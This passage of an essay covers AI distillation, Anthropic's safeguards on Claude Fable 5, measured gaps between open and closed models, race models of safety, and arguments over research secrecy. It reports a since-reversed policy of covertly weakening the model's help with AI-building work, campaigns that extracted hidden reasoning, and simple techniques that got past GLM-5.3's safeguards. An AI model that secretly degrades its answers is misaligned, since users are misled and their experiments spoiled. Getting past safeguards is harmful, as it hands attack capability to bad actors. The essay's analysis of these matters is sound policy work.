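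Hiding the reasoning did not keep the general approach rare for long. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which showed its reasoning in full. But hiding a model's reasoning does make that model harder to copy, and developers still do it. Anthropic returns a coded reference instead of Claude's raw reasoning, and its servers use the reference to look up the full version when a conversation continues.

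Copiers have worked hard to recover hidden reasoning. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to turn the coded references back into full reasoning, and Anthropic has been strengthening its defences in response. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. It also stops honest users from checking how the model reached an answer.

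### What the fear of distillation changed in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests for signs of distillation. If the classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic's stated reason was that copying Fable could spread nearly frontier-level capabilities, which others could then release without suitable safeguards.

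This barrier limits the quality of a copy, but the copier still receives answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until that launch. Zhipu's behaviour fits the design. According to Infobae, it targeted Fable's cyber capabilities, found the defences too hard to break and turned to Opus 4.6. It also used 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning from Opus 4.8. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5, the less restricted version that only selected users can query.

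Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions trigger any of its safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as well as distillation. That figure doesn't measure how often the distillation classifier stops a legitimate customer. A customer building training data for a harmless small model could look much like someone trying to copy the model.

Anthropic also introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5. The rule covers all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. The company promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It said the data would help it catch new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms. It did not specifically mention distillation, but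 distillation campaigns that only become visible across thousands of requests are hard to detect without records.

Business customers give up some privacy for this and have reason to ask what else Anthropic looks for. In March 2026 the company quietly introduced checks for signs of Chinese users, such as time zones and proxy connections. It withdrew them after a researcher found them, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*.

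### The hidden limits on help with building AI

A rival can use a model to help develop its own AI systems without training them on the model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba did this too, using Claude to work on its training infrastructure and research new model designs. Fable 5's most disputed restriction addressed this kind of use.

The system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, described the restriction. If a user asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing a pretraining pipeline or specialised chips, Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user. It could do so by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights.

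The secrecy caused much of the anger. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning help without telling the user. A refusal delays a researcher, but a secretly weakened answer can ruin an experiment. A researcher whose code performs badly may abandon a good idea, or publish a negative result that the restriction caused. Safety researchers face the same problem, because much of their work involves training models.

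Anthropic quickly changed course. Fable now refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and the user receives a notice either way. This prevents corrupted experiments, but customers still can't use Anthropic's best public model for work that might compete with Anthropic. *Behold Mythos!* compares this to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competing applications on Windows.

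The comparison leaves out the danger that worries Anthropic, since a rival word processor cannot help anyone attack a power grid. But the competition objection is stronger against the limit on AI development than against the distillation classifier, which stops people from copying Anthropic's work, because the limit also affects people who want to build their own system without copying. Anthropic would need a separate argument that those people are dangerous, and the restriction applied to everyone, including developers who might be more careful than Anthropic.

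As recently as September, the American agencies advised developers to subtly alter their output to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Secrecy helps against a copier, who would notice an open block and switch accounts. But a developer that wrongly suspected a customer would be selling that customer bad answers, and the customer would not know to complain.

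### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. His reason, given in the July statement that Anthropic published, is that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so Chinese developers can build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

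American officials make claims at least as strong. The September advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the named companies build models. It also criticized the famous $5.6 million training cost figure for a DeepSeek model for leaving out the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up.

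Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's performance to original changes to its architecture. The Ministry of Commerce pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That argument is partly fair, since nobody can distil a model before it exists, but a copier can start from the previous model and switch quickly to the new one, as MiniMax did.

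The accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 looks weaker than the rest. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made it in July (Quartz, 2026). K3 came out on 16 July, only weeks after Fable, and Anthropic had disabled Fable for part of that time. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which appears to be Zhipu's. Moonshot may well have learned a lot from the Opus models, but distilling Fable can hardly account for most of K3's capabilities.

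The best evidence for Amodei's claim is what happened when copying became harder. In November, sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A company would be unlikely to go to that trouble if the data were only a minor convenience. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month and said a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times larger. If that is right, the company's own research also matters a great deal.

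None of this separates the effect of distillation from that of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with at least several months at the time, if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, but gives no separate figure for either. Anthropic also has a convenient explanation for any outcome, since it can credit chip controls if Chinese developers fall behind and blame distillation if they keep up.

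Amodei is probably right about what distillation can do for a company that already has good engineers and a strong model of its own. It does not follow that the same company would be years behind without distillation. A developer that sells the public access to its prototype may therefore shorten its lead by some months, but it cannot predict how many.

### What governments did in 2026

Distillation itself is not illegal, and US export controls were written for chips and software. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. American developers can enforce their terms of use by closing accounts, but this has little effect on a reseller with thousands more.

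The US government therefore began with warnings. On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the government promised to share intelligence with American developers. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

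Congress considered penalties for distillation attacks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against them, and Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to be improperly using the output of American models. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to technology that foreigners access through the cloud.

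The threats escalated after Kimi K3 appeared in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were both options for responding to covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. A company on the Entity List is effectively cut off from American technology unless its suppliers get a licence. In mid-November the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to Bessent's July statement.

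American and Chinese officials also discussed the problem in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing has reason to be reluctant, because its industrial policy encourages distillation, though not specifically of American models, to meet factories' need for small, cheap AI systems. But some Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output.

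Cooperation between the American companies may matter as much as sanctions, because Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta suggests that one developer's safeguards shift some of the copying to other developers' models. Anthropic already shares technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud providers. In its June letter, it asked the government to clarify antitrust rules so that competitors could share more.

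## How long a lead lasts and what a close rival does to caution

A developer's lead is hard to observe, because outsiders see only the models that it and its rivals have released. As a proxy, researchers measure how long the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed model, whose weights stay with its developer. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone with enough hardware can run a model with the same capability.

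### Measured gaps

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built to track progress over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the weights became public. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, by then 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so any estimate depends partly on when the researcher measures it.

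Raschka's numbers show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175. Epoch AI gets similar results with its own general index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

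The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index is based on tests, which leave out things that matter in a real attack, such as defenders who notice and respond.

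The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in July, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck in one through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Both gaps were narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

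Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from the research non-profit METR on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, since the gap Epoch AI measured had grown slightly, and Mozilla is an advocate for open models.

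All these numbers could understate the leader's advantage by about half. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, and they pay attention to the tests that everyone reports.

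How far a rival lags also depends on its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla compared models running on commercial providers' servers. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A state agency with a data centre may therefore be four months behind the frontier, while a criminal with one good computer is much further behind.

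Private models could make the true lead longer or shorter than estimated. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the leader's advantage longer. But followers hold models back too. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model was not open-weight. And an American developer's closest rival is usually another American developer with a closed model. Amodei estimated that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a prototype can probably expect a lead of two to ten months, and should plan for the low end if it's worried about another frontier company.

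### What an announcement gives away

Copying a model used to take longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it without publishing the weights. Several companies built models of similar size over the next year or so, but Meta didn't offer researchers the weights of one, OPT-175B, until two years after the paper. Ben Cottier's 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that the main obstacle to imitating GPT-3 was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering experience.

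DeepSeek released R1 within four months of o1, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning. The announcement of o1 had still helped competent rivals a lot, because it revealed that a model could learn through trial and error to reason at length, and that its answers improved with more training and more thinking time.

News of a success can change a rival's decision even when it contains no technical detail. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million project that would be worth $300 million if it worked. If its managers think the chance of success is 20%, the expected value is $60 million and they turn the project down. If a competitor's demonstration then raises their estimate to 70%, the expected value becomes $210 million and they go ahead. The engineers also know that some method works, so they will keep trying after failures that might otherwise have ended the project.

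It's hard to say how much of R1's speed came from this, since DeepSeek may have started similar work before it heard of o1. The case of GPT-3 also suggests that an announcement does little for people who can't afford the computing power. The effect should be strongest for the rivals that a frontier developer worries about most, which are well funded, already have good engineers and lack only confidence in the approach.

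This makes a public warning risky. OpenAI took the risk with GPT-2 when it described the model while withholding it, and Anthropic took it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with similar abilities had arrived. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed the model and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues claim that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, not that it does it equally well. Z.ai had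 also been distilling Claude, so the Mythos Preview announcement may have contributed little to GLM-5.3's abilities.

### A race in which caution costs speed

A lead matters for safety because a developer can use it to take precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

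How much the teams mind losing to each other also matters. The paper calls this enmity, *e*, and assumes it is the same for every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a lead of *L*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The rival has two options:

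- Let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s − L*. The rival then wins and can expect almost *s − L*.

The rival overtakes only if

*s − L > s(1 − e)*, which simplifies to *s > L ÷ e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *L ÷ e*, or 1 if that is lower, and still win. A higher level would lose it the race, and a lower one would add danger for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula in their paper, without the algebra.

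With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster to 75%. A lead of 0.8 or more allows complete safety. These units do not correspond to months, so Anthropic can't use the model to work out how careful it could be with a three-month lead. But the results suggest that shortening a small lead is much worse than shortening a very large one.

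### What theft does in the model

Armstrong and colleagues do not include theft, but it is easy to add. Suppose a thief steals enough to reduce the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, and both teams know it. The leader has to cut its safety level from 0.75 to 0.25, so the theft triples the chance of disaster even if the thief never finishes a model of its own. If the thief steals everything, the lead and the leader's safety level both fall to zero. A developer with a lead of 1.2 could lose a third of it and still maintain complete safety.

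If the theft is secret, the leader still believes that its lead is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.75. The thief is only 0.2 behind, so it can win with a safety level just below 0.55. The chance of disaster is then about 45%, compared with 75% when both sides know about the theft. But the thief wins the race, which a developer with high enmity was trying to prevent.

In this example, a false alarm is worse than a secret theft. If the leader wrongly thinks that spies have reduced its lead to 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Developers have reason to be careful with claims that rivals are right behind them, especially since public benchmarks may make the gap look half as large as it is.

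### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum *m*. A larger *m* makes capability matter more in the race and corner-cutting matter less.

When teams know nothing, a small cut in safety, *x*, raises a team's chance of winning by about *x ÷ m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e*. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so with *n* equally likely winners the cost is *x ÷ n*. The benefit and the cost are equal when *s = m ÷ (e × n)*. If that comes out above 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for the other conditions. With an enmity of 0.8, they give these chances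 of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *m* = 1 | Two teams, *m* = 2 | Five teams, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 63% | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% | 60% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because each has to assume it is average. Teams that know each other's capabilities sometimes find that they are nearly level, which gives both a strong reason to skimp on safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but it then rarely wins unless the others are weak too.

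Danger doesn't always rise with information, although the paper's abstract implies that it does. With two teams and *m* = 1, teams are slightly safer when they know everything than when each knows only its own capability. The paper discusses such exceptions, which occur when skill counts for little and enmity is low enough. They matter because a developer constantly tests its own models, so it can't really choose complete ignorance. In practice it can choose only whether to tell others the results, and the paper's model doesn't show that either choice is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

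### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

In the race model, only other developers matter. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, looks at the people who would use the capability once it exists. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many with few resources.

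Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no restrictions. The comparison is from society's point of view rather than the developer's. Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate *r* per year. The chance that it has found one after *t* years is

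*1 − exp(−r × t)*.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers get a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year, so they take about 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and take about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would have given everyone the model, raising the share with access by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

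Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey cautions that this does not make release the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so release adds nearly 100 points for them. If a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a sophisticated attacker's, release has a net benefit of 11 points before counting the opportunists. Release becomes harmful overall once a unit does more than about a ninth as much damage in an opportunist's hands as in a sophisticated attacker's, even before counting any harm from being unable to recall the weights.

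Commey's simulations varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations, and each of the four policies came out best for some of those combinations. How often each policy came out best depended heavily on the ranges Commey allowed for the inputs. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer should try to estimate than for arguing for or against openness.

One of those estimates is how fast defenders can act. A head start helps only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment also happens at a constant rate, *d*, and attackers have rate *a*, then the chance of this within a window of *w* years is

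*d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − exp(−(d + a) × w))*.

With a six-month window and defenders who need three months on average, the chance is 74% at Commey's baseline rate for attackers. If attackers need only five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, it falls to 60%. If the defenders need a year, it drops to 24%. In this example, slow defenders reduce the chance more than fast attackers do.

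Defenders can also help attackers by accident. In an October 2026 experiment that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fixing a flaw therefore doesn't protect users until they install the update, and in the meantime attackers can use the public fix to find the flaw.

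Commey's most questionable assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026 one of the most important substitutes was a Chinese open-weight model, which became available to both groups on the same day. If both groups get substitutes mainly from such releases, they wait about equally long, and withholding a model does little to put defenders behind. Attackers who can steal or distil the withheld model would still gain its capabilities earlier, but there are probably few of them.

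In June, Uren (2026) argued prematurely in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. In AISI's July tests, the best open-weight model only matched closed models from February or earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. The argument was much stronger by the end of September, but by then Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so the short delay had been useful.

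### What the race model leaves out

The most important simplification in the race model is that each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. If it reduces speed by only *k* units, the same algebra gives the leader a maximum safety level of *L ÷ (k × e)*. With a lead (*L*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, cutting *k* from 1 to 0.25 raises that maximum from 0.25 to 1, the same increase as quadrupling the lead.

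In practice, precautions vary a lot in how much they slow a developer down. Basic security causes little delay, and training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, used up time. A developer with a short lead should probably start with the measures that take little time and put some of its research into making the slower ones faster.

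In the race model, every team also understands the danger. If the rival instead thinks precautions are useless and is willing to drop all of them to win, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead, however friendly the two teams are. With a lead of 0.2, this lowers the leader's safety level only from 0.25 to 0.2 at an enmity of 0.8, but from 0.67 to 0.2 at an enmity of 0.3.

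More rivals make a long lead less likely. When capabilities are random, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *m ÷ (n + 1)*, so going from two teams to five halves the gap. This is one reason the number of developers near the frontier matters, even if most of them never lead.

The assumption of a single, final race is harder to judge. Since 2024 followers have repeatedly caught up within months, and losing one round has not kept them out of the next. If that continues, coming second is tolerable and developers can be more careful than the model suggests. But a developer may expect AI to start improving itself fast enough to make the next lead permanent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously, but note that other scholars think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Theft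 would then leave more room for caution, because no developer could expect a permanent lead.

### Limits that bind everyone

In the race model, both teams would often do better with an agreement. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.05. If both kept a promise of complete safety, the leader would still win, and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.2. But the rival could cheat by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, which would win it the race and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8, so such an agreement needs inspections or penalties.

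An agreement also needs to offer the loser something. If enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing from the leader's success, so it has no reason to sign. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through shared technology, common aims or joint projects. A promise to share the benefits of a successful AI would have a similar effect.

A developer with close rivals can be somewhat more careful on its own, but it has a strong reason to want rules that slow its competitors too. Amodei's essay of November 2026, which both disclosed Anthropic's training delay and called for guardrails, is some evidence that developers see the problem this way. Critics can fairly reply that a company near the front also benefits commercially from rules that hold back everyone behind it.

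Opponents of a slowdown think the main danger is losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also argue that such AI could make the world more stable, for example by reducing human misjudgement in a crisis.

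Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose a race it helped to start, and that both countries could lose control of the AI. A race could also make nuclear war more likely, because each side would fear that the balance of power was shifting and might hand more military decisions to machines. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it. If they are right about China, American developers may be making the false-alarm mistake, giving up safety to stay ahead of a rival that is not trying to overtake them. But it is risky to rely on this assumption alone, because a rival's intentions can change faster than a safety programme can catch up.

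The opponents' strongest point is that an agreement would be hard to enforce. Rendall and colleagues themselves note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They add that advanced AI might help monitor agreements, but that is little help to governments that want an agreement before they build such AI.

Limits within one country are easier to enforce. If a rule slowed all American developers equally, none would need to worry about losing a few weeks to another American company. The important lead would be the one over Chinese developers, which Raschka estimated at about three months and which may be longer on private benchmarks. That helps explain why Amodei supports domestic guardrails as well as chip controls and action against distillation. The guardrails would use some of the American lead for safety, while the other measures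 are meant to extend it.

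## The case for closed research and its critics

A developer that wants a longer lead can ask governments to slow its rivals, and it can also keep its own discoveries secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most demanding case for secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that studies AI alignment, published it in 2022.

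### Why Yudkowsky thinks a leak would be fatal

His argument has five premises.

- The project needs its AGI for a protective task. It wants the system to do the minimum that will stop a later, less careful project from destroying the world.
- For at least a year, the project has a powerful system that it can't yet align well enough for this task.
- During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, give up transparency for more capability, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately.
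- Someone would do so. Yudkowsky treats disaster as automatic if the code reaches the wider world. If it reaches several governments or groups of commercial spies, he thinks disaster extremely likely, because at least one of them will misjudge the alignment problem and each will fear the others.
- Ideas can be enough. A rival that learned the project's key ideas and design lessons could build an AGI that nobody can align, with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

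If all this is true, the project must keep both its code and its ideas secret. It also needs a lead of at least a year over less careful competitors, who might otherwise build their own system during the dangerous year without stealing anything.

A rough example shows how much leaked ideas could help a rival. Suppose 200 researchers need five years, or 1,000 person-years, to build the system. If knowing the ideas cut the labour to a tenth, a rival team of the same size could build it in six months, assuming the work divides evenly. If the ideas leaked at the start of the dangerous year, the rival would finish six months before the careful project could safely use its own system.

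### What he counts as adequate secrecy

Yudkowsky grades projects on six qualities, three of which concern copying: closure (the ability to keep research inside the project), security, and the resources to build a lead.

| Grade | Closure | Security | Resources and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Researchers can keep a discovery unpublished, at some personal cost | Random people can't wander through the building | Enough money and talent to attract more of both |
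| Improving | A closed group inside the project guards its findings with the leaders' approval | "Your little brother cannot steal the IP"; encryption and nondisclosure agreements | At least a year ahead of the general field on a chosen goal, provided DeepMind doesn't get there first |
| Adequate | Everyone on the project agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort; staff pass government-style screening; guarded servers have no outside connection | Two years ahead of anyone else |
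| Excellent | No grade given | Military-grade protection | One leading project that good researchers join and that others think it unwise to compete with |

Security described as "improving" is still inadequate. Adequate security should stop roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL4, but the disconnected servers are an SL5 measure. Yudkowsky doubted that a project should even try for military-grade protection, because whoever supplied it would probably end up in command of the project.

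The need-to-know rule matters because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have full access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 people and 18% with 200.

If a project with adequate closure merges with a more open one, Yudkowsky gives the merged project the lower of the two closure grades. This makes cooperation between developers risky, even though it might otherwise be the best way to end a race between them.

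### Which premises carry the conclusion

Developers would need a much shorter lead if the dangerous period were brief. If they could align a finished system in a month, for example, a thief would have little time to use what it stole. Yudkowsky gives no measurement for his figure of a year, which he calls his most likely scenario and bases on his view that alignment is extremely hard.

The conclusion depends just as much on the claim that an unrestrained copy would destroy the world at once. If a copy would do serious but limited damage, a developer would have to weigh the chance of a leak against the benefits of outside help. People have downloaded the leaked LLaMA model and many stronger ones without a catastrophe, but these are not AGIs of the kind he describes, so they provide little evidence either way.

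The claim about ideas looks weaker than it did in 2017 when applied to small groups, because they can no longer afford to train a frontier model. It is still plausible for a well-funded company or a large state, the rivals he worries about most.

Even if all the premises hold, secrecy is only part of what he asks for. He also wants trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and someone in technical control who understands alignment deeply. In 2017 he thought no project came close to meeting these requirements. A company that doesn't meet them may prevent a catastrophic leak by keeping its research secret, but it can't use his argument to justify trust in what it builds.

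By his standards, no developer in 2026 could safely build such a system. Measured leads range from about two to ten months, and Anthropic doubts that it can isolate its networks within a year or two. Anyone who accepts the premises should therefore probably conclude that nobody should build the prototype yet, secretly or openly.

### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI began with a policy of openness. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk launched it in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". They expected that many people with many AIs would keep any bad actor in check.

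Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence, publishes the principles and then pauses to do safety work, Dr. Amoral can download them and build it immediately, so openness lets the most careless person decide how soon it is built.

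Alexander accepted that openness could work if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since the many owners of similar AIs could then restrain one another. He thought openness would be disastrous if AI improved suddenly and was hard to control. Sudden improvement would be a reason for secrecy even if control were easy, because a malicious owner could overpower a government before it could respond.

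So far AI has improved fast but in steps, with several developers close together. That is closer to the conditions in which openness makes sense. But the case for openness also assumes that AI is easier to control than it has been, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Alexander's post to Musk and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, answered that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment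 purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that Musk had understood the plan, but the main text of its post ended the quotation before the words about recruitment. Those words show that a company can have selfish reasons for openness as well as for secrecy. In 2016 good researchers wanted to publish, and OpenAI needed to hire them away from richer companies.

The founders had also planned for exceptions. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, three weeks before the launch Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* acknowledging that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. Altman's public promise the previous December had contained no such exception.

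The Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 made the change public. It said that OpenAI still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and start helping it. Under Yudkowsky's rule about mergers, such a project could accept the help only if OpenAI's people met the project's standard of secrecy.

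OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

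By then, OpenAI had closed much of its research while selling access to its models. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes the company's 2026 principles, in which OpenAI defends gradual release by arguing that society has to deal with each new level of capability. Gradual release helps the public see what AI can do, but it also gives rivals models to distil.

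### Closed research at MIRI and Anthropic

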